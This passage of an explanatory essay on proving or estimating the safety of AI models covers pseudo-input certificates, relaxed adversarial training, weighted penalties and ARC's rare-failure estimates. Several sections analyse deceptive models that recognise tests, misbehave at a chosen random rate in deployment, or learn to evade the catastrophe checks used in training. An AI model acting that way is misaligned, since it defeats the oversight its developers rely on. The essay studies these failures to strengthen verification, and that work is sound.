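So s is at least −1.5. Each pair contributes (1 − xixj)/2 to f, which is 1 if the switches disagree and 0 if they agree. Adding the three contributions gives f = (3 − s)/2, which is at most 2.25. This is below 3, so the line certifies that the catastrophe cannot occur.

The limit is 2.25 instead of 2 because the proof's bound must also hold for pseudodistributions. A pseudodistribution is a set of numbers treated as the averages of x1, x1x2 and so on under some probability distribution. The numbers only have to pass the tests that the proof system can apply. Here, this means that the average of any squared linear expression must not be negative. An average of 0 for each switch and −½ for each product meets this condition. These numbers imply that each pair disagrees 75% of the time, for an average of 2.25 disagreements. No real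 distribution can have this average, because f never exceeds 2. The numbers also imply that x1 + x2 + x3 is always 0, but three odd numbers cannot add up to 0.

Coverage and dominance hold automatically in this example because every real setting of the switches is also a pseudodistribution whose averages are the values at that setting, and f is the same for both.

If the proof may also use squares of quadratic expressions, it can rule out the false averages. For these switches, (1 + s)² equals 4(1 + s), so s is at least −1 and f is at most 2, which is the exact limit. Proving this tighter limit requires many more terms when there are many switches. With 100 switches, the simpler proofs use 4,950 products of two switches, and the stronger ones also use 3,921,225 products of four. Both numbers are far smaller than the roughly 10^30 entries in a complete list.

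The triangle relaxation fits the same description. In Christiano's terms, the adversary there attacks an extrapolation of the network.

### Certificates without a formal specification

Each of these proofs needs a formal definition of catastrophe, such as f = 3. Christiano hoped to do without one by extending an external catastrophe check, such as a person's judgement, to pseudo-inputs. He said, without elaborating, that the dual would then have a "subtle statistical interpretation" and would no longer be a traditional certificate.

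The switches may illustrate what he meant. The one-line proof works because f is a polynomial, so anyone can rewrite it in terms of a square and check the algebra. If a person decides by looking at the switches whether a setting is catastrophic, there is no formula to rewrite. Developers could collect the person's verdicts, train a model to reproduce them and prove a bound for this learned check. The proof would be exact for the learned check, but the evidence that the check matches the person's judgement would be statistical. If the two agree on 99.9% of a million pseudo-inputs, they disagree on a thousand, and any of these could be a catastrophe that the check misses. Training an AI system against the check can make this worse, because it rewards the system for whatever the check fails to flag.

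Some researchers now aim for an estimate rather than the proof a verifier would want. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a researcher's personal account of the plan at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team would use a model's weights and a description of its inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

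ARC's example comes from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30 has a score of 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we compute 1,000 of the scores and find that 520 are 1 and 480 are −1. Ordinary sampling takes their average, 0.04, as its estimate for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumptions that the scores average 0 and are independent of one another, so the 1,000 known scores move it only to 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

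Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0, but nobody has proved the independence assumption. ARC concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly, so the estimator doesn't supply the bound that the argument for soundness requires unless its error is also bounded. ARC expects that whenever such an assumption fails, it fails for a structural reason that researchers could find and build into the estimate. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of this.

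### Who judges catastrophe

Dominance requires the check to recognise every catastrophe. Christiano counted this problem, specification, among the two main problems with verifying powerful AI systems, because it is unclear what the proof should be about. At first sight it seemed to him more like an "unfixable deal-breaker" than the other problem, complexity. It is very hard to prove anything about a model that does interesting computation, but he thought this might be manageable if developers could train the model to be easy to verify, and if the property were easy to satisfy with room to spare.

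Christiano suggested two responses besides extending an external check. Developers could learn a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. They would have to trust that model, but it could be much slower and more reliable than the deployed system because it would not need to run during deployment. Alternatively, they could build the overseer from many consultations of a simpler process. A trusted model of the simpler process would then yield a trusted model of the overseer, and verification could extend this trust to each stronger system in turn. The first system in the sequence would still need a specification, perhaps one that covered only a narrow range of questions. Christiano found none of his suggestions satisfactory on its own.

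Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the specification problem still seemed to rule out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. He argued that a central difficulty of AI safety is that people cannot write down a good specification of what they want. He thought developers could in theory use verification only to pass guarantees from one model to another, but that this would take a lot of resources in practice because most verification techniques assume unlimited, fast access to the specification. For example, a person who judged one case a minute without a break would need almost two years to judge a million cases. Developers would also have to extend the specification from the judged cases to all possible inputs.

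Christiano replied that the specification didn't have to be faster than the model. In his scheme it would take somewhat more compute to run than the model, so it should increase the compute needed for verification only somewhat. Shah accepted this, but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments. Christiano doubted this was true in general. He said verification might not add much compute if the property is easy to satisfy (for example, if a random model already has it) and the task uses almost all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the compute required was not a clear obstruction.

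This agreement concerned the resources needed to consult a specification. Shah initially objected that nobody can write a good one, and reducing the resources each query needs doesn't correct a wrong answer.

A narrower property may be easier to specify. Hubinger's candidates for acceptable behaviour include non-deception and corrigibility (roughly, letting people correct the system or shut it down). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to keep the list of objectives short. According to an earlier result by Nayebi, alignment faces inherent complexity barriers when there are too many objectives, even if the agents have unlimited computing power and need only reach approximate alignment. Nayebi therefore proposes a small set of values for corrigibility.

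A short specification is easier to state and check, but dominance also requires that every catastrophe violate the specification. For example, a system that accepts every correction could still cause a disaster before anyone thought to correct it.

Hubinger later distinguished between whether a model is catastrophic, whether it has the chosen property, and whether the overseer believes it does. He set two basic conditions. First, a model with the property must not be catastrophic. Second, if a model is not catastrophic, the overseer must be right whenever it believes that the model has the property. These conditions don't establish dominance, because the second applies only to models that are not catastrophic. Both can hold while the overseer accepts a catastrophic model that lacks the property, for instance because the model has deceived it.

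Hubinger left this gap on purpose, because he didn't want to rely on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool. He instead required that training never produce a deceptive model. Training must begin with a safe model. A buffer of harmless models that fail the check must separate the models that pass from the catastrophic ones, and it must be wide enough that no single training step can cross it. Within the buffer, every step must lead away from the catastrophic models. He wanted training to avoid even the catastrophic models that the overseer can detect, because penalizing a model that deceives badly may teach it to deceive better. These conditions concern every step of training, so a check on the finished model cannot confirm that they hold.

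The overseer can also remain uncertain by default, as in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and accept a model only if the model is transparent enough that the overseer would have noticed a problem. This protects dominance, but the overseer will also reject a good model that isn't transparent enough. Hubinger thinks the most critical question for the whole approach is whether a capable model can be transparent enough.

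### Who delimits the real inputs

Developers of a text-only chatbot can include every string that the interface accepts, but this may not be enough for coverage, because the string alone may not determine whether a response is catastrophic. An instruction to open a valve may be harmless or disastrous depending on the pressure in the tank, which the prompt may not mention. For dominance to hold, a representative must therefore include the relevant facts about the world, and the set must cover every combination of prompt and facts that could arise.

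In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) assign this task to a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. To provide safety guarantees, they propose combining it with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which shows how far the system satisfies the specification within the world model. They argue that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, whereas developers often care about outcomes. The world model should include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively, so that it serves as an outer bound on the world.

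The team ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator produced by machine learning. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models that people can test against existing scientific ones, and at level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. A level 4 model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

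Level 5 would ensure complete coverage, but a specification at this level has to be about the system's decisions, not their outcomes, for the reason the commenter on Christiano's 2016 essay gave.

Even a perfect physical model would be incomplete. Skalse and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, not only on the laws of physics. Physical theories are also reliable only within certain domains, so the team would require the system to stay within them. The pressure controller could similarly keep the valve shut whenever a reading exceeds 99. The new sensor would then cause no catastrophe, provided that a closed valve is safe. This works because the controller can easily tell that 105 is out of range. A language model that advises a company may have no comparable way to tell that its situation lies outside the world model.

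Developers could also use samples to learn what the inputs are like. The ARC researcher considers sampling acceptable for learning about inputs, but not about the model's behaviour. Training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature in this way. The argument is weaker when hostile users choose the inputs. The researcher says ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs and, recently, very little on which behaviour to reward.

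People are especially hard to model. Skalse and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the world model could instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier could check the specification against all of them.

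For a self-driving car, the set might let every nearby driver brake or swerve at any moment. Like interval propagation, this approach has the weakness of including too much. If all the drivers could swerve towards the car at once, it might be able to guarantee safety only by staying parked. A narrower set would let the car drive but might leave out something people actually do. The team warns, for example, that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, so deployment itself could make a set based on earlier driving incomplete.

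## Why searching for failures does not give a bound

Relaxed adversarial training and neural network verification both use a set larger than the set of real inputs, but they get opposite kinds of limit from it. A verifier computes a number that no score in the set can exceed. An adversary tries members of the set one at a time, and the highest score it finds shows only that the worst score is at least that high. If L is the adversary's highest score and U is the verifier's limit, then

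L ≤ max of C(M, α) over P ≤ U.

The argument for soundness needs an upper bound U below the threshold t. A lower bound L below t is not enough, because the maximum could be anywhere above L.

Suppose that any score of 1.5 or more is catastrophic. A model's worst score is 2 on real inputs and 5 on the larger set, but the worst score the adversary finds is 1. The model passes because 1 is below 1.5, but it is unsafe because some real input scores 2. The adversary never tried that input's representative in the set. A verifier for the same set would have to return at least 5, so it would reject the model.

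The larger set also changes what a successful search proves. If an ordinary adversary finds a concrete input that scores 2, the developers know that the model is unsafe. If a relaxed adversary finds a pseudo-input that scores 4, the model may still be safe, because the pseudo-input might not correspond to any real input. A relaxed search on its own therefore proves neither safety nor danger, but it can expose rules, such as the factoring rule, that an ordinary search would never trigger.

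Christiano gave a reason to expect that any search will miss many failures. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching then finds 24 failures, and a search a thousand times as long finds only 34. If a million deployed copies each met new situations as fast as the adversary tried them, they would reach the 44th failure within a year.

### What would close the gap

An exhaustive search would give a bound. This was practical for the pressure controller, which had only ten descriptions to check, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it processes) has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to check.

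If the set is continuous, developers can test a grid of points, provided they know how fast the score can change between points. For example, suppose a state is a single number, the grid points are 0.1 apart and the score changes by at most 3 per unit. Every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so if the highest score on the grid is 1, no state scores above 1.15. But a grid this fine over the 784 pixels of a small image would have more than 10^800 points.

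A certificate would also close the gap. In the |x| network, an adversary that moves towards higher outputs within the triangle relaxation reaches y = 1, which weak duality proves to be the maximum. It reaches the maximum because the problem is a linear program, where every local maximum is also global. There is no such guarantee when the catastrophe check relies on a person's judgement or on another neural network, so the adversary might stop at a local maximum of 1 when there is another of 5 elsewhere.

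The remaining option is Christiano's second condition, that the adversary can easily find a failure whenever one exists. If this holds, an unsuccessful search proves that no failure exists. But developers would need a reason to believe that the condition holds. They could hide a hundred failures in test models and count how many the adversary finds, but even finding all of them would show only that it can find the kinds of failure they had thought to hide. According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Christiano regarded building a good adversary as the most fundamental obstruction.

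The adversary has an easier task in Hubinger's version because his overseer is uncertain by default, so the adversary only has to show a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. If the model is opaque, the adversary can name any failure that the understood parts of the model don't rule out. If the model is transparent, the adversary should be able to read off the failures directly. Finding no plausible failure is therefore stronger evidence of safety than finding no actual failure, but it still depends on every dangerous model having a plausible failure that is not too hard to find.

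### What clean tests are worth

Tests can still provide evidence without giving a bound. Hubinger calculated how much evidence they provide in a simple case, in which developers run a model n times, see no catastrophe and then deploy it for m more runs. He assumed that the runs are independent and that the model has the same unknown probability p of behaving acceptably on each one. He also assumed a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing.

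After n clean runs, the probability density of p is (n + 1)p^n, which is concentrated near 1. The chance that the next m runs are also clean is the average of p^m under this density, or (n + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance of at least one catastrophe in deployment is therefore

m/(m + n + 1).

When m = n, this is about one half, so after a million clean tests there is about an even chance of a catastrophe in the next million runs and about a 1% chance in the next 10,000. A service that answers a billion queries a day gets through a million in 86 seconds. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1% would take about a thousand times as many clean tests as deployment runs.

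Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative because developers may have good reason to think catastrophic behaviour is rarer than it implies. The risk of disaster is also lower if one failure does no lasting harm. If a disaster requires d failures and the chance of at least one failure is ε, Hubinger estimates that the chance of disaster is roughly ε^d. For example, if the chance of at least one failure is 1%, the chance of a disaster that requires two is about 0.01%.

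The formula assumes that test runs and deployment runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Hubinger thinks that ensuring this would seem to require that there be no detectable differences between the two. Even then, a model that wanted to fail in deployment could do so at random. To pass n tests and then fail at least once in m runs, it would choose the p that maximises

p^n(1 − p^m).

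The maximum occurs at p^m = n/(m + n), so a model that passes the tests then fails in deployment with probability m/(m + n), almost the same as under the uniform prior. With equal numbers of tests and deployments, such a model would pass the tests half the time and, if it passed, would have a one-half chance of failing in deployment.

### Models that recognise tests

If the model can tell tests from deployment, clean tests may be no evidence that it is safe in deployment. Suppose a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, but causes a catastrophe in one in 10,000 real runs. After a million clean tests, the formula gives a risk of about 1% over the next 10,000 runs, when the true risk is 63%. Another million tests would lower the estimate, but the true risk would stay the same.

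Current language models have part of the ability this requires. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. On its measure, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that the model rates every evaluation as more likely to be a test than any real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

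A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether their models did. The evidence is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a finding that models' explicit remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do.

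Small gaps are reassuring about average behaviour, but they don't justify the independence assumption for rare catastrophes. A model that misbehaved on one in 100,000 real queries, and never in a test, would show a gap of only 0.001%, far too small to detect in such a study.

### An early attempt with human adversaries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the Redwood Research team hoped to build an extremely reliable filter for story continuations in which someone is injured. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

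The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries and watched how the classifier's score changed as they edited. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased the passages that had fooled the classifier, and people checked that the results still contained injuries. In the last round, contractors rewrote passages describing injuries with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

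These attacks took longer against the final classifier. Contractors with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to fool it, compared with 13 minutes for the original. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Human raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones, even though the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

However, the team measured no improvement on ordinary stories. Its test set contained 100,033 labelled passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and a classifier from an intermediate round missed three. Even a test set this large produced too few failures to show which classifier was the most reliable.

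In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He thought the contractors had relied on a handful of similar strategies and left other parts of the space unexplored. He also loosely linked the search time to a deceptive model that waits for a clear sign of deployment before failing, and the miss rate on ordinary stories to one that fails at random, too rarely for tests to catch.

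Follow-up work by the team showed that the longer search times guaranteed little. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. The team also found that the classifier had not properly learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, although most were injurious. The team concluded that its first public account had been too positive.

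The project is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the team blamed some failures on a small model and a vague definition of injury, and said it had retrained too rarely. But the project illustrates the lower-limit problem well, since a different searcher with the same tool soon found a worse failure.

### Failures that training leaves behind

Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as well. The remaining failures therefore seem to have been there from the start, and three rounds of training had not removed them. The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks and becoming more likely to flag anything written in it. That would improve its score against similar attacks without making it safer on other inputs.

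The same thing can happen with pseudo-inputs. Suppose an adversary that can alter activations flips the factoring rule's internal switch during a prompt about the weather, and the model receives a penalty. Training could remove the rule, or it could make the rule also depend on a second neuron, which turns on whenever the prompt contains two very long numbers. In the second case, flipping the switch alone no longer has any effect, so the penalty disappears. But a real prompt that contains the factors turns on both the switch and the second neuron, so the model is as dangerous as before.

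The adversary could respond by flipping both neurons. But if the rule came to depend on thirty neurons, only one of about a billion combinations would trigger it. That combination is in the pseudo-input set, so the whole set could not be certified. An adversary trying combinations at random would probably still miss it. The model would have learned to behave well on the pseudo-inputs that it can tell from real inputs. This can happen without the model planning it, because the penalty favours any change that stops the adversary from succeeding.

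Christiano saw a similar danger in finding failures with interpretability tools and then training them away. Many rounds of this may leave only the failures that people cannot understand. He advised developers who were at all unsure of their methods to treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Hubinger's reply

A commenter on Hubinger's proposal objected that adding the catastrophe check to the training loss produces a model that appears to satisfy the check. If the model doesn't really satisfy it, the commenter argued, training has made the bad behaviour harder to detect and has in effect taught the model to deceive.

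Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns but replied, in line with his later conditions on training, that the check only needs to work before a model becomes deceptive. Until then, developers face an ordinary overfitting problem, in which training exploits accidental flaws in the check, and he thought this was solvable. He hoped to use the check to enforce a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia (roughly, not pursuing long-term goals).

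His post includes a way to put this into practice. Suppose that a trusted version of the model can reliably oversee its successors for fewer than r training steps. Just before that limit, the developers use the trusted version to search the intermediate versions for the first one that behaves unacceptably, and retrain from just before it. If r is 1,000, they can find that version with about ten checks by repeatedly halving the interval, provided that the behaviour persists once it appears.

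The reply narrows the problem considerably, since a model that isn't deceptive should be much easier to oversee. But developers have to know r. If they estimate it by looking for signs of deception and finding none, they again have only the result of a search. Overfitting can also be serious without deception, as when the injury classifier failed to flag an obvious death.

### Training penalties and final checks

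The same check can be more trustworthy when developers apply it only to the finished model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a checker that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with what training optimises. It adds that a system with situational awareness may exploit either kind.

For example, suppose that 10 of 100 training runs would produce a dangerous model, and that a check recognises nine of the ten. If the developers use the check only after training, they reject nine models and keep 91, one of which is dangerous. If they instead put the check into the training loss, six of the nine detectable models might lose the dangerous behaviour while three keep it in a form that the check misses. Four models would then be dangerous, and the developers would have lost a warning because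 all 100 pass.

This problem arises only if the check can miss failures. If the check gives a sound upper limit, training cannot push that limit below the threshold while a catastrophe remains, so Wong and Kolter could safely train on the same quantity they used as proof. But a training penalty need not be sound if a sound check follows. Some certified training methods penalise a smaller set and verify the network afterwards. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary's search could also be a useful penalty, but developers would need separate grounds for trusting the finished model.

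If developers retrain after every rejection and submit the new model to the same check, they are selecting for models that pass it, even though the check never enters the loss. Suppose that every training run produces a dangerous model and that the check has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the danger each time. It will then take ten attempts, on average, for a dangerous model to pass.

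## Weighting pseudo-inputs by how likely they are

A simple penalty treats every description in the pseudo-input set alike, so developers need a rule that keeps impossible descriptions out. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* instead weights each description by the probability that the deployed model will receive an input that fits it. The adversary may propose any description, but unlikely ones add little to the penalty.

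### The weighted penalty

Let x be a random input from deployment, and let F be the event that the model behaves catastrophically on x. For a description α, the overseer estimates the probability that x fits α and the probability of F if it does. The adversary looks for the α with the largest product

P(α) × P(F | α),

and that product is the penalty.

Suppose that one message in ten million will contain the factors of RSA-2048. A model that always misbehaves when it sees them gets a penalty of one in ten million. A model that misbehaves only if the message is also dated 1 January gets 1/365 of that penalty, or about 3 in 10 billion. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, the description "contains a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis" has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty, however the model would react to such a proof. An overseer who doesn't know whether the hypothesis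 is false would give the description a small weight instead of zero.

The penalty now measures how often a failure happens, although catastrophic behaviour is by definition something that must never happen. A rate per message can also hide how failures cluster. The figure of one in ten million might combine a 10% chance that somebody publishes the factors with a rate of one message in a million afterwards. Ten billion messages would then have a 90% chance of producing no failures and a 10% chance of producing about 10,000. Hubinger notes that one could treat deployment as a concrete set of inputs instead of a distribution. The natural weight for the description would then be the chance that at least one input in the set fits it, which is about 10% here.

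### Why the largest product is a lower limit

By the definition of conditional probability, each product is the probability that x fits α and the model fails on it:

P(α) × P(F | α) = P(α and F) ≤ P(F).

The inequality holds because the inputs that fit α and cause a failure are a subset of all inputs that cause a failure. It holds for every α, including the one that gives the largest product. The penalty is therefore a lower bound on the true failure probability, not an outer bound, even with a perfect adversary and perfect probabilities.

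The penalty can be far lower than the true risk. Suppose a model fails whenever a message contains one of 1,000 passwords. Each password appears in one message in a million, and no message contains two. If every description has the form "contains password number k", each product is one in a million, and so is the penalty, but the true risk is one in a thousand. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, the penalty implies 1,000 failures a day, while the expected number is a million. Training could also remove 999 of the 1,000 triggers without reducing the penalty.

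### Descriptions that cover every input

Adding up the products restores an upper limit, provided that the descriptions α1, …, αN cover every input between them:

P(F) ≤ P(α1) × P(F | α1) + … + P(αN) × P(F | αN).

If no input fits two descriptions, the two sides are equal. If some descriptions overlap, the sum counts some failures more than once, which makes it too high but still sound. In the example, the developers would add the description "contains none of the passwords", because otherwise the sum would miss any failure on messages without a password. The model never fails on such messages, so the sum is exactly one in a thousand.

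The sum is at most N times the largest product, so the weighted penalty is informative when a few descriptions cover every possible input. With the ten pressure ranges of the earlier controller, the true risk is at most ten times the penalty. But covering all possible text with descriptions specific enough to assess could take an enormous number of them, and even very small estimates can add up to a large total. If there are a million descriptions and the overseer cannot get any estimate below one in a billion, it cannot prove that the total is below one in a thousand.

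Broader descriptions also close the gap. The description "the model behaves catastrophically on this input" has probability P(F), and the model fails on every input that fits it, so the product is P(F). The simple penalty had to exclude this description, but it is harmless with weights because a safe model gets a penalty of zero. However, it doesn't make the overseer's task easier, because the description's weight is the failure probability the overseer is trying to estimate.

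Hubinger wrote in a footnote that the largest product equals the true risk if and only if some description fits exactly the inputs on which the model fails. A commenter showed that the "only if" part is wrong. If the set contains only the description "an input", which fits everything, the product is 1 × P(F), which is the true risk. The correct condition is that a description with the largest product fits every input on which the model fails (ignoring failures of probability zero), though it may also fit harmless inputs. For example, if all 1,000 passwords are in capital letters, 10% of messages contain a word in capitals, and the model fails on 1% of those messages, then "contains a word in capitals" gives 0.1 × 0.01, the full risk of one in a thousand. But to get this figure, the overseer must know that the model fails on 1% of such messages, which is harder than judging what happens when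 the model sees one particular password.

### What the overseer must get right

The argument for soundness now depends on the overseer's probabilities. Hubinger's first condition for success is that whenever the overseer believes the risk of catastrophic behaviour in deployment is below some small number ε, it really is. His second is that for any model with a risk above ε, some description would convince the overseer that the risk is above ε. The thousand passwords violate the second condition if the set of descriptions contains only single passwords, but Hubinger allows the set to be as large as necessary, so it could include "contains any of these thousand passwords".

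An error in P(α) has the same effect as a gap in coverage. An overseer who thinks a pressure reading above 99 is impossible does not penalize a controller that opens the valve at 105. An error in P(F | α) breaks dominance, because the overseer then misjudges what the model would do.

Hubinger expects P(α) to be hard to estimate because doing so requires a good understanding of the situations that will arise in deployment. He adds that, because the overseer is an amplified version of the model, the same knowledge could help a deceptive model choose when to misbehave. The overseer's estimates can be vague for most descriptions, as long as it can still bring the combined probability below its initial estimate.

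P(F | α) seems even harder to estimate, because the overseer may be unable to produce a single input that fits α. Hubinger gives two reasons for hope. First, he assumes that a condition the model can't test doesn't affect the probability of failure, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions the model can recognise. Second, an amplified version of the model should be able to identify all of those conditions. The assumption fails when facts hidden from the model determine whether its output does harm, as with the earlier instruction to open a valve. Even if the overseer knows which conditions matter, the overseer still has to estimate how likely failure is under each.

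Hubinger calls the requirement calibration, but it is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires estimates to be right on average. Suppose an overseer assigns a risk of one in a million to each of 1,000 models. If 999 of them never fail and the other fails once in 1,000 runs, the average risk is one in a million, so the overseer is calibrated, but its estimate for the dangerous model is 1,000 times too low. Training also favours models whose risk the overseer underestimates, which is presumably why ARC's plan calls for an adversarially robust estimator.

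### Uncertainty about opaque models

Hubinger guards against such errors by having the overseer stay highly uncertain about any model it cannot see into, but the weights limit how much this helps. Suppose the overseer has no idea what an opaque model would do if it saw the factors of RSA-2048, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at one half. If one message in ten million contains the factors, multiplying the two probabilities gives one in 20 million, so the model passes the test for this pseudo-input at any threshold above that.

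The protection therefore has to come from broad descriptions. For "an input", P(α) is 1, and the penalty is the overseer's overall estimate of the risk. If the overseer assumes a risk of one in a thousand for opaque models and the threshold is one in a million, it rejects them all. But it must not lower its estimate just because tests come back clean. Under the uniform prior from the previous section, a million clean runs reduce the estimated risk of the next run to about one in a million, and a model that recognises tests would easily produce those clean runs. A transparent and safe model starts with the same assumed risk, so the overseer needs evidence from inside the network that justifies an estimate below the threshold.

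An overseer who answers questions in words has no obvious way to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. ARC has been looking for ways to calculate such probabilities from the network itself.

### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks how likely a model is to fail a catastrophe check on a random input from a given distribution. If failures are rare enough, even billions of samples will contain none, but the network's structure may still show how one could happen. In ARC's example, the check flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If a separate feature of the network makes it too large in each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the risk can be estimated as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, without finding an input that activates all 20 features.

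The multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If a single cause switches on all 20 together, the true risk is 1%, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10^38.

ARC thinks rough estimates could suffice for one important purpose, distinguishing deceptive models from benign ones. Catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model chooses such actions deliberately, and even if it is very good at recognising tests, it will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its estimated risk could therefore be noticeably higher than a benign model's, even though both are tiny.

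ARC's simplest method for real networks approximates each layer's activations by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with one dimension per neuron. A Gaussian is determined by its means and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. The method starts with a Gaussian for the inputs, computes the means and covariances after the next layer, and replaces the resulting distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output.

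The |x| network from earlier shows that a Gaussian approximation can have exactly the right mean and variance and still badly underestimate the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let any output above 4 be catastrophic. The two ReLU neurons each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and their covariance is −0.16. Their sum, y, therefore has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 4 with a probability of about 5 in 100 million. The true probability that |x| exceeds 4 is about 6 in 100,000, more than a thousand times as high.

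Developers could use such an estimate in training by choosing the input Gaussian that maximizes the estimated risk, then training the model to lower that risk. The adversary's pseudo-input would then be a whole distribution, specified by its means and covariances.

ARC considers layer-by-layer methods fundamentally flawed, in part because they give weight to combinations of activations that no input produces. These methods also keep no record of how the network computed each value. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method without a record of how the first was computed treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

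### Counting solutions to a formula

Computing these probabilities exactly is at least NP-hard in general. ARC uses a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, to argue that useful estimates may be possible anyway. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x3 is false or x4 is true", each of which requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold. The task is to estimate the proportion of variable settings that satisfy the formula, meaning that they satisfy every clause.

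A clause with three different variables rules out one of the eight combinations of their values, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a random setting would satisfy a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. For one of ARC's examples, which has three clauses and five variables, this estimate is 67%, and the correct answer is 20 of the 32 settings, or 62.5%.

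The estimate can be far worse for a formula with a pattern. With 500 clauses, the estimate is (7/8)^500, or about 10^−29. But if every clause includes the condition "x1 is true", then every setting with x1 true satisfies the formula, and the correct probability is at least one half. ARC describes two refinements that account for such patterns. One uses the number of true variables, which helps when most clauses favour true variables over false ones. The other uses linear regression to combine the effects of individual variables for which the clauses strongly favour one value. It has a lower average error on random formulas but can return a "probability" below 0 or above 1.

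Suppose that a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain formula. If somebody picked the formula at random, (7/8)^C is exactly the average probability of catastrophe over all the formulas they could have picked, and ARC considers it a reasonable estimate. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low, but the information needed to correct it was available during training. ARC therefore hopes to build up the estimate alongside the model, starting from the assumption that the network is random and updating on everything that training used to shape it. ARC hopes that this would reveal deliberate catastrophic behaviour without requiring a solution to a problem that is intractable in general.

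### The choice of input distribution

All these estimates concern a distribution that the developers specify, and ARC concedes that they may have little bearing on the risk in practice. It suggests adding noise to the training data so that the distribution covers more situations. In the extreme, a uniform distribution over all inputs gives some weight to every catastrophic input. But nearly all of its inputs are gibberish, and the catastrophic ones among them may look nothing like those that will occur. ARC also suggests treating a red team (people or programs that try to provoke failures) as a distribution. Even if the team never finds a failure, its procedure has some probability of producing one, and developers could estimate that probability.

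Neither approach catches every deceptive model. If a model expects to encounter a particular input that would give it a good opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and the red team doesn't know about that input or cannot construct it, the estimate may miss the danger entirely. ARC would need to understand future inputs as well as the model does. Hubinger's penalty requires the same understanding because it depends on P(α).

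### Rare outputs of small language models

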